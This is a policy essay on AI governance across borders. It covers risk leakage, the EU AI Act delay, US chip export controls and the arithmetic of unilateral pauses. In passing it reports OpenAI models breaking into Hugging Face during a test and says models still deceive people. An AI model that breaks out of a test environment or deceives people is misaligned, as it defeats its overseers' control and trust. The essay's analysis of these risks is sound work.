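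Moving AI development abroad to avoid a rule does not always raise the risk. A company that trains the same model abroad, with the same engineers and safety tests, has not made the model more dangerous. Even if no company moves, a rule can shift risk abroad if a less careful rival takes over the work. It is hard to tell whether a rule has had this effect. Chinese models were improving quickly before any new American rule, so a stronger Chinese model released after one would be weak evidence that the rule had shifted work to China.

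### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Compute can be counted, so it could be regulated like carbon dioxide. Christoph proposes a trading system for large training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training, and developers would buy and sell permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. For example, a run of 100 units would require 50 permits if evaluators gave the developer a multiplier of 0.5 for being careful, or 200 if they gave it a multiplier of 2 for being careless.

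The multipliers are needed because, in Christoph's words, "compute is not harm". Unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the danger of a training run depends on what the developer builds and how carefully. Even with accurate multipliers, AI risks would add up like tonnes only in some cases.

When separate developers could each cause an accident, a stricter rule at home can lower the total risk even if it raises the risk abroad. Suppose a domestic and a foreign developer each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If a rule reduces the domestic risk to 4% but raises the foreign risk to 13%, the rise abroad offsets half of the reduction at home. The chance of at least one disaster still falls, to about 16.5%.

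Other dangers depend on the most advanced system. Suppose an AI model can design a new pathogen only if it scores above 95 on a capability scale. Without the rule, the best domestic model would score 100 and the best foreign one 90. A rule that holds domestic models at 92 removes the danger for now, however many foreign projects continue. But if engineers and chips then move abroad and raise the best foreign model to 96, the danger returns. Domestic capability has fallen by 8 points and foreign capability has risen by 6, a leakage rate of 75%. A limit on carbon emissions would still keep a quarter of its benefit at that rate, but this rule keeps none.

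For deliberate misuse, the least careful developer may matter most, because attackers can choose among models of similar ability. Suppose a domestic model's safeguards stop 50% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a foreign model's stop 60%. If a new domestic rule raises the 50% to 99%, attackers switch to the foreign model, and the share of attempts that succeed falls only from 50% to 40%. Making the domestic safeguards perfect would not reduce it further. In this example, risk moves abroad because users switch models, even though no developer relocates.

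Leakage can also be negative. Foreign developers who learn from a leader's publications, or train on its models' outputs, may slow down when the leader does.

### Rules on development and rules on sale

A rule on development, such as a licence requirement for training models above a certain size, covers only work done inside the country. Foreign developers don't need the licence, and a domestic company can avoid it by training abroad. A rule on sale covers anything sold in the country, wherever the developer is based, so a company that still wants to sell there can't avoid the rule by moving.

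*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, explains that Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has an exception for fair use, and then offered the service to Europeans as well. European copyright law did not cover the scanning because none of it took place in Europe. If a country's AI law likewise covered only domestic work, a company could train a model abroad and still sell it in that country.

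The EU's AI Act mainly regulates the sale of AI systems. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit decisions. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act can apply to a company anywhere in the world if its system affects the EU market.

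A developer may still have a reason to train its models outside the EU and sell them in Europe. Its copyright policy must comply with EU law, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere.

Rules on the sale of AI are also weaker against dangers that arise before any sale. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which required no customers. A government also has trouble keeping out a model that anyone can download from a foreign website. Online gambling companies have similarly long served countries where they are illegal, because their sites are difficult to block.

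### How a rule can spread abroad

A large market's strict rules can spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to make one product for every country than to make several versions. This is called the "Brussels effect". After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in every iPhone worldwide from the iPhone 15 onwards.

Whether a company applies one country's rule to all its customers depends partly on costs. Suppose an AI company could meet a European rule by spending €20 million to change its model for everyone, or €50 million to maintain a separate European version. It would choose the first, and customers in other countries would get the same safeguards without a law of their own. But if the safeguards also reduced its sales outside Europe by €100 million, the separate version would be cheaper.

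Some AI rules are therefore more likely to spread than others. Required testing for dangerous abilities before release is more likely to spread because the same tests cover every country where the developer sells the model. Required labels on AI-generated pictures are less likely to spread because a developer can easily switch them on in one country and off in another. A company can also avoid a European rule by keeping its model out of Europe, in which case the rule changes nothing elsewhere.

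### A model of regulatory competition

Lancieri and colleagues combine these possibilities in a three-step model. It contains no equations or probabilities, so it cannot predict how often each possibility will occur.

A government first decides whether to regulate an activity on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. Evasion is harder for a company that depends on large physical assets, which a government can seize, and easier for one that sells something over the internet. AI falls between the two. A finished model is easy to send abroad, but training one requires a large data centre. The developer can, however, rent that data centre in another country.

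In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. The United States extended its law in 2018. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, so Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over such data wherever they keep it. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, even for digital products, partly because companies anticipate this kind of response.

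Competition between governments makes evasion more attractive. A country with loose rules gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies that move there, while other countries bear some of the harm. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of its incentives. Once there, companies can press the government to loosen its rules further.

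If many governments extend their laws abroad, companies face conflicting duties. They must pay lawyers to understand each law and engineers to build different versions of their products, and they lose some of the savings from selling one product everywhere. The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from scale. The last column of the table below applies the model's four outcomes to risk leakage.

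| Outcome | When it occurs | Example | Likely effect on risk leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several local regimes** | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | Some leakage, because looser regimes remain available |
| **International harmonisation** | Separate rules are costly, and governments can agree | Cooperation on competition law | Little among the participants |
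| **Brussels effect** | One product is cheaper than several, and other governments don't object | USB-C ports | Could be negative, because standards rise abroad |
| **Fragmentation** | Governments insist on their own rules despite the cost | Rules on online content | Foreign developers continue under their own rules |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation, perhaps between the United States and Europe. They doubt that the EU can export its rules, because other governments consider AI too important to let foreigners regulate it. If they are right, Europe can protect its own customers from some products but can't rely on its market to make foreign development safer.

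Their forecast for AI's inputs looks weaker. They expected access to data to replace chips as the main bottleneck, yet chips still limit developers in 2026. This makes evasion harder, because governments can find a large data centre more easily than a copied dataset.

### The argument that regulation gives away the lead

Opponents of safety rules often argue that a country can't risk adopting them while its rivals develop AI faster. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers considerably, and being first makes a country safer despite the dangers of hurrying.

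Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a test of math problems, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. Yet private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

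But a small gap in test scores can still mean a lag of several months, as it did for Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. Defenders of racing can also argue that chip shortages or self-improving AI might make future leads last longer.

Abiri's point that rapid spread makes a lead less valuable also weakens the case for regulating alone. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a careful country's rules may delay the danger only until a less careful country catches up.

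Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Companies that took part raised 15% more funding, and the scheme cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a series of reforms began in 1992, and 9.9 months in the most recent period.

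These examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that companies move faster with regulation than without it. Even the shorter drug review would take longer than the whole Chinese lag. Abiri also presents a survey finding about digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies, as early evidence from AI regulation. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth.

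China's experience is more relevant. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public AI services. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months, according to research that Abiri cites. Once companies had standardised their paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The first companies to face a new rule may therefore wait much longer than later ones.

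Opponents of regulation who warn about lost speed have a stronger case against rules on development than against rules on sale. A six-month ban on training delays the next model, while a six-month wait before release costs a company sales but its researchers can spend those months on the next model.

Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. He cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. If AI rules had a similar effect, they would protect the largest developers from smaller competitors more than they would slow those developers down.

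The third premise is about security. Abiri argues that hurrying makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, and that rivals soon obtain the same capabilities through leaks, theft or imitation. Defenders of racing reply that a democracy should build the most powerful AI before an authoritarian government can use it to entrench its values, and that safety researchers need access to frontier models. Abiri answers that researchers already have this access and still can't prevent models from deceiving people, and that rules can require tests and gradual release without stopping research.

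Abiri is more persuasive about some rules than others. Making domestic laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA gives a country some protection whatever models foreign developers build, but limiting domestic training gives it much less if a foreign developer builds the same model. Abiri also argues that early rules on chemical weapons gave the countries that followed them a lasting advantage, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty, so it provides little evidence about a country that restrains itself alone.

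If Abiri is right about all three premises, a country would be safer with strict rules even if its rivals had none. This would not be the prisoner's dilemma that the phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests. Governments would then need better information more than an agreement, but they would need the agreement if he is right only about the shared danger.

### What companies have done

Critics often blame Europe's weak technology industry on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small companies. But she attributes most of the gap with the United States to other causes, including fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

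Bradford's explanation concerns the whole gap, so it can't show how much investment the GDPR moved. A direct test would compare investment in similar European and American companies before and after 2018. It would also need to compare companies that handle a lot of personal data with those that handle little, because other changes in the European economy would affect both. Even a clear result would be an imperfect guide to the effects of AI safety rules. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe, so a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

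Evidence about relocation is often just what companies say they might do. Abiri cites a survey by the British organisation Tech Nation in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But Tech Nation stressed shortages of skilled workers and of capital for growing companies, and founders who consider moving may stay. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. Such a threat is easy to make and may help to weaken a law.

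Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both decided not to release their latest AI models in Europe, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is market withdrawal rather than regulatory arbitrage, because neither company had to move its development. Both could go on improving the models for users elsewhere, so the risk from developing them stayed the same unless the lost sales slowed that work.

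### The EU's postponement of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the AI Act. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

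The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. EU governments put more emphasis on competition when they gave their final approval. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the decision, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calls it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The release also refers to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, but names no company that had left because of the Act.

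The postponement is therefore evidence that governments fear losing business, not that business has left. Abiri similarly describes how British policymakers delayed an AI bill partly because they worried that strict rules might scare off investment. Such fears can weaken rules even if no company would have moved.

The delay also may not help European companies much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act regulates too much, yet she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. The delay does give companies a reason to launch early. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500, though systems used by public authorities are not generally exempt. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore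 avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes.

The EU did not postpone its rules for frontier models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for general-purpose models continue as planned, including the systemic-risk duties for the largest models. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, from December 2026.

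### What measuring risk leakage would require

None of these cases shows a frontier training run leaving a country because of a safety rule, or a foreign developer speeding up because such a rule held back its competitor. Frontier AI therefore has no figure comparable to the leakage rates for carbon pricing. To estimate one, researchers would need to know where companies train their models, where they would have trained them without the rule, and how dangerous each run was.

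Cloud companies could supply part of this information. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies already hold enough billing and technical data to work out how much compute a customer uses, and probably whether the customer is training a large model. A government could also regulate data centres by ownership rather than location. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, such an American rule could cover many training runs abroad. Heim and colleagues still think several countries would have to adopt the scheme, or developers would move to places with less oversight.

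Records of compute would show whether training had moved, but not whether it had become more dangerous. Cloud companies can't currently tell whether a customer has run a particular safety test unless they have direct access to the customer's code and data.

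## What happens when one state curbs another's progress

A government can try to slow another country's AI developers instead of limiting its own. The main example is the US export controls that have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The United States can enforce these controls while promoting AI at home, and most of the direct cost falls on chip companies that lose Chinese customers. The controls are possible because most leading AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

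### Four years of changing controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its H100 chip that exchanges data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover such chips. It replaced the connection-speed test with one based on processing power relative to a chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China indirectly.

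In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the controls aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

American policy then became less consistent. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). In April, the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to satisfy the previous limits, as The Cairo Review recounts. In May, it announced that it would not enforce Biden's rule. But in December, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the much more powerful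 H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. From January 2026, officials judged applications for chips up to that level case by case rather than refusing them by default, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its most ambitious rule so far, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. Its text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

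A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. American operators are not exempt from this part of the rule, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

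The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures can both be right because they count different chips, implying about 16,000 units for each older chip and 36,000 for each newer one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice this much computing power each year without a licence.

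The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for certain approved companies.

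BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The exemption doesn't cover software that generates content. Above the threshold, a Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad to recommend videos but not to run a chatbot.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories, which helps explain why TSMC began suspending some Chinese orders that month.

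Enforcement now depends heavily on governments outside the US–China rivalry. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or tighten controls on the chips they can buy. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If other host countries don't monitor their data centres, American officials will have to rely largely on what suppliers and operators tell them.

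The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill to give it clearer authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. A court could limit the controls on renting while leaving those on shipping chips in place.

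### How Chinese developers get around the controls

The best estimate of scale is for smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. Without them, China would have about 1.3 million instead of about 2 million. The estimate is necessarily uncertain because smugglers conceal their shipments.

Chinese companies rented more chips abroad because the law appeared to allow it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as the controls tightened. Data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy the chips. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.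 Because the rented chips belong to foreign companies and are outside China, they are missing both from estimates of the chips Chinese companies own and from estimates of the chips in China. Chinese developers have had more compute than either estimate suggests, but how much more is unclear.

Domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but that share can rise without any increase in domestic production. For example, if Chinese companies bought 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and controls then cut the foreign chips to 14, the domestic share would rise from 10% to about 42%. The 41% figure shows that foreign suppliers have lost much of the market, but not that Chinese suppliers have replaced all of those lost sales. Chinese chipmakers also can't buy EUV machines, and the controls limit their access to advanced memory.

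More efficient training lets developers do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A data centre with 750 H100s, roughly the new rule's threshold, could do that much work in about five months. The figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and frontier models now take much more computing to train. Even so, a cluster near the threshold can be useful for developing models.

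Efficient methods don't necessarily help China catch up, because American companies can adopt them too. Suppose Chinese developers would have had 200 units of compute without controls but have 160 with them. If the shortage leads them to a method that is 25% more efficient, their 160 units do the work of 200, and the controls haven't set them back. If they publish the method and an American company with 1,000 units adopts it, that company can do the work of 1,250 units, and the controls would have sped up progress at the frontier.

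Distillation depends more on access to a stronger model's outputs than on chips. The accounts that three Chinese companies allegedly used to copy Anthropic's models averaged about 670 exchanges each. Chip controls can make training harder but can't stop anyone from collecting outputs. The November rule removed an unenforced control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but that control did not cover outputs either. American companies have to detect and block such copying themselves, though a distilled model still tends to lag behind the model it copies.

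### How far behind Chinese models are

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag reflects differences in both country and openness, because it compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. To measure the gap between the countries, researchers would compare the best Chinese model of any kind with the best American one. Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January, a Chinese closed model matches it in May, and a Chinese open-weight model matches it in July. Comparing the open-weight model with the American one gives a lag of six months, even though China caught up in four.

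The two gaps may be similar in practice, since many of China's best models are open-weight. Comparing published models would also understate the American lead if American companies keep their strongest systems for internal use longer than Chinese companies do.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how many people each country can serve with its best models, which depends on compute. The Cairo Review describes the H20, which the Trump administration banned in 2025, as a chip for running finished models. A shortage of such chips could slow Chinese companies' growth without widening the measured gap between their models and American ones.

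### What the gap would have been without controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them. Nobody can observe the second number. If the actual lag is six months, these are some of the possibilities:

| Lag without controls | Lag with controls | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 6 months | Added 4 months |
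| **6 months** | 6 months | None |
| **8 months** | 6 months | Shortened the lag by 2 months |

The last row would be true only if the shortage made Chinese developers so much more efficient, or the government so much more determined, that they gained more than they lost. This seems unlikely over a few years, but the published gaps can't rule it out.

Comparing the years before and after the export controls doesn't help much in measuring their effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, so there was hardly any race in modern chatbots before then. The controls have also changed nearly every year, and chips that companies bought before a rule keep working for years afterwards. A Chinese model released in 2025 might reflect the 2022 limits, chips bought legally in 2023 and chips smuggled in 2024.

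The narrowing of the gap between 2025 and July 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed, since China might have caught up completely without them. It's also unclear whether the controls caused the remaining gap. European companies have had much freer access to Nvidia's chips and still make far fewer notable models than China, which suggests that money, engineers and demand matter too. China has plenty of engineers and a large market, so more chips would probably have helped it more than they helped Europe.

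A curb can slow a company down without stopping it from producing a strong model, so two different conclusions about DeepSeek's success can both be true. The Cairo Review treats DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that Chinese firms could develop advanced AI despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute.

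### Whether the controls buy time for safety

Supporters of the controls can argue that a longer lead gives the leading country time to test its models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public capabilities and enmity at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%.

That result depends on the leader having only one follower, but American companies also compete with each other. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. If controls increase its lead over China to nine months, it is still only one month ahead of OpenAI, and it would still lose first place if it delayed three months for tests. American companies could use the extra time for safety only if they slowed down together or their government made them. There is also a danger on the Chinese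 side, because in Stafford and colleagues' model a hostile follower that expects to lose may gamble on systems it doesn't understand.

The controls could also help even if no one slows down. If a Chinese open-weight model took nine months instead of six to match the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws, software companies would have three more months to repair those flaws before anyone could download a tool for exploiting them. This argument is stronger than the hope that a leader will use its advantage to be more cautious, because it depends only on delaying the spread of dangerous abilities. It doesn't apply to accidents with American models during those months.

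Officials have mostly defended the controls on national security grounds. The stated purpose of the November rule is to keep American computing power from supporting weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the goal is to keep that lead, a delay for safety tests seems counterproductive.

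Some safety work took place after the controls began. The Cairo Review says the process that started at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 created a network of government safety institutes, which began working with leading companies on tests for dangerous abilities. But Britain started that process, and there is no sign that the companies took part because export controls had given them more time. Anthropic connected the two subjects in March 2025, when it urged the US government both to improve its security testing and to maintain strict chip controls.

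Federal policy has since moved away from using the lead in this way. President Trump revoked the duty to report safety information, and the November rule does not require American developers to test a model or delay its release. The government has not required companies to use any time the controls gained for safety.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Opponents argue that the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. The changes in Chinese policy after 2022 and the rapid growth in the domestic share of the market support this argument. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Nvidia's related argument that the AI Diffusion Rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". The Cairo Review adds that lost sales leave American and allied chip companies with less money for research.

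Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, and the lost sales may matter less while chips are scarce. If TSMC can make only a fixed number, Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to American or European customers instead. The controls may therefore do little to reduce the world's total compute. They mostly change who has it, and some of the chips denied to China may speed up frontier AI development in the United States.

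China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can account for only part of its effort. They give China more reason to make advanced chips but also make it harder to do so, because they restrict equipment and memory as well. The lack of equipment holds Chinese companies back now, but the stronger motive may matter more in the long run as they learn to replace foreign suppliers.

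The balance therefore depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose China would have had 100 units of compute every year without controls. With them, it has 60 a year until 2030 and then 120, because it has built a larger domestic industry. The controls leave China with 40% less compute if the most dangerous systems become possible in 2029, but 20% more if they become possible in 2033, when the United States can no longer cut off the supply. People who expect very powerful AI soon have more reason to support the controls than people who expect it later.

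### What the controls do to cooperation

Beijing objected to the November rule within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another, as the rule does when it regulates a Malaysian data centre's Chinese customers. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry also asked Washington to settle the dispute through consultation.

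Chinese experts told the same state-run newspaper, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, that such measures would not stop China's steady progress in AI. Beijing's strong objections nonetheless suggest that the controls made some difference and that Chinese companies valued their access to foreign data centres, although a government might also object on principle to another country regulating its trade.

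China has retaliated against American controls before, including by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. The Cairo Review argues that the controls also block progress on global safety standards and raise the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. Supporters can reply that Beijing has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, and that it might be less interested in an agreement if it already had all the chips it wanted.

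The evidence so far is mixed on whether chip controls hinder cooperation. They did not make it impossible, since China agreed to talks on AI safety after four years of controls. But the November rule came days before the two presidents met, with the first AI dialogue approaching, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect both the meeting and the dialogue. After the meeting, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs were among several problems that would test the improved relationship.

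The United States could also use the controls as a bargaining tool, by offering more chips in return for inspections or limits on dangerous training. It has already relaxed them at least twice for other reasons, without requiring China to do anything about AI safety. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A month later, President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200 chip to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

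## The case for and against holding back alone

Unilateral restraint means that a state slows or stops part of its own AI development without a matching commitment from others. Export controls, by contrast, slow down another country's developers. The usual objection to unilateral restraint is that rivals would take over the work, leaving the state weaker and the world no safer.

The objection is stronger against some forms of restraint than others. A government could halt all work on more capable models, or only training runs above a certain size. It could set an end date, or wait until researchers can show that the next systems are safe. It could act unconditionally or make an offer, such as pausing for three months and extending the pause only if its rivals join. An offer is still unilateral at the start, because the government gives up time before it knows how others will respond.

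A company can also hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026, but its domestic competitors can then carry on.

### The argument that others will take over

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. This kind of argument needs four premises:

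- Rivals are close enough behind to take the lead soon.
- They will not slow down when the leader does.
- Their AI would be at least as dangerous as the leader's.
- Losing the lead would cost more than the risk that restraint avoids.

If any of them is false, the argument fails, although restraint might still be a bad idea for other reasons. For example, a state that was years ahead could pause without losing its lead, but the pause would still delay new medicines.

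### How long a pause delays the frontier

Suppose two countries advance at the same speed and the follower is *g* months behind. The leader then pauses for *d* months. If it would have reached some level of capability in month *t*, it now reaches that level in month *t* + *d*. The follower gets there in month *t* + *g*, as it would have done anyway. The frontier advances when either of them does, so

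delay to the frontier = the smaller of *d* and *g*

If the leader is six months ahead and pauses for four months, it delays the frontier by four months and keeps a two-month lead. If it pauses for 12 months, the follower takes over after six, so the frontier is delayed by only six months and the leader ends up six months behind. In the second half of that pause, the leader falls behind without slowing the frontier any further.

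When there are several rivals, *g* is the gap to the closest one that keeps working. Suppose an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of its best Chinese competitor. If it pauses alone for three months, it delays the frontier by one month. If the US government pauses all American companies for three months, that delays the frontier by three months.

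By this formula, even a permanent American halt would delay the frontier only by China's lag, which is several months by recent estimates. But the formula holds only if the follower can keep up its speed without the leader's work to learn from.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops this assumption. The follower in his model advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. If the gap is *G*, the follower's own research gains *a* points a month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after

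*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months

For example, take a follower that is 100 points behind. Each month it gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap through diffusion. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, so it is about six months behind a leader moving at that speed. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to copy. After six months the follower is still about 31 points behind, and it needs 12 months in total to catch up. The leader can therefore pause for twice as long as its six-month lead suggests before it is caught.

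The leader in this example could also slow down instead of stopping. As long as it gained at least 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of its normal speed, the follower would never overtake it, though the lead would keep shrinking.

The 12 months are an assumption, however. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and works backwards from them to conclude that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. With the same 12 months, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American work. Distillation and published research suggest the share is above zero, but some Chinese methods are original, and American companies copy them too.

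A follower might also speed up, perhaps because it hires the leader's engineers or because its government sees a chance to win. If it is six months behind and advances 25% faster than the leader did, it catches up with the paused leader in 4.8 months, then moves the frontier forward faster than the leader would have. If the leader stays out, the delay disappears two years after the pause began, and from then on AI is more advanced than it would have been without the pause.

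Compute that builds up during a pause shortens the delay as well. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year even while the leader is paused. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to finish what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a pause of *d* months at the start, it needs *x* further months, where

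2^(*d*/12) × (2^(*x*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

With a 12-month pause, *x* is about 11.2, so the leader finishes the takeoff period in month 23.2 instead of month 18, a delay of only about five months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to limit data centre construction as well as model training.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

Supporters of racing often say that China will push ahead whatever the United States does. The American Enterprise Institute pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to develop superintelligence. The plan shows that a large Chinese company has this ambition, but not how the company or the Chinese government would react to American restraint.

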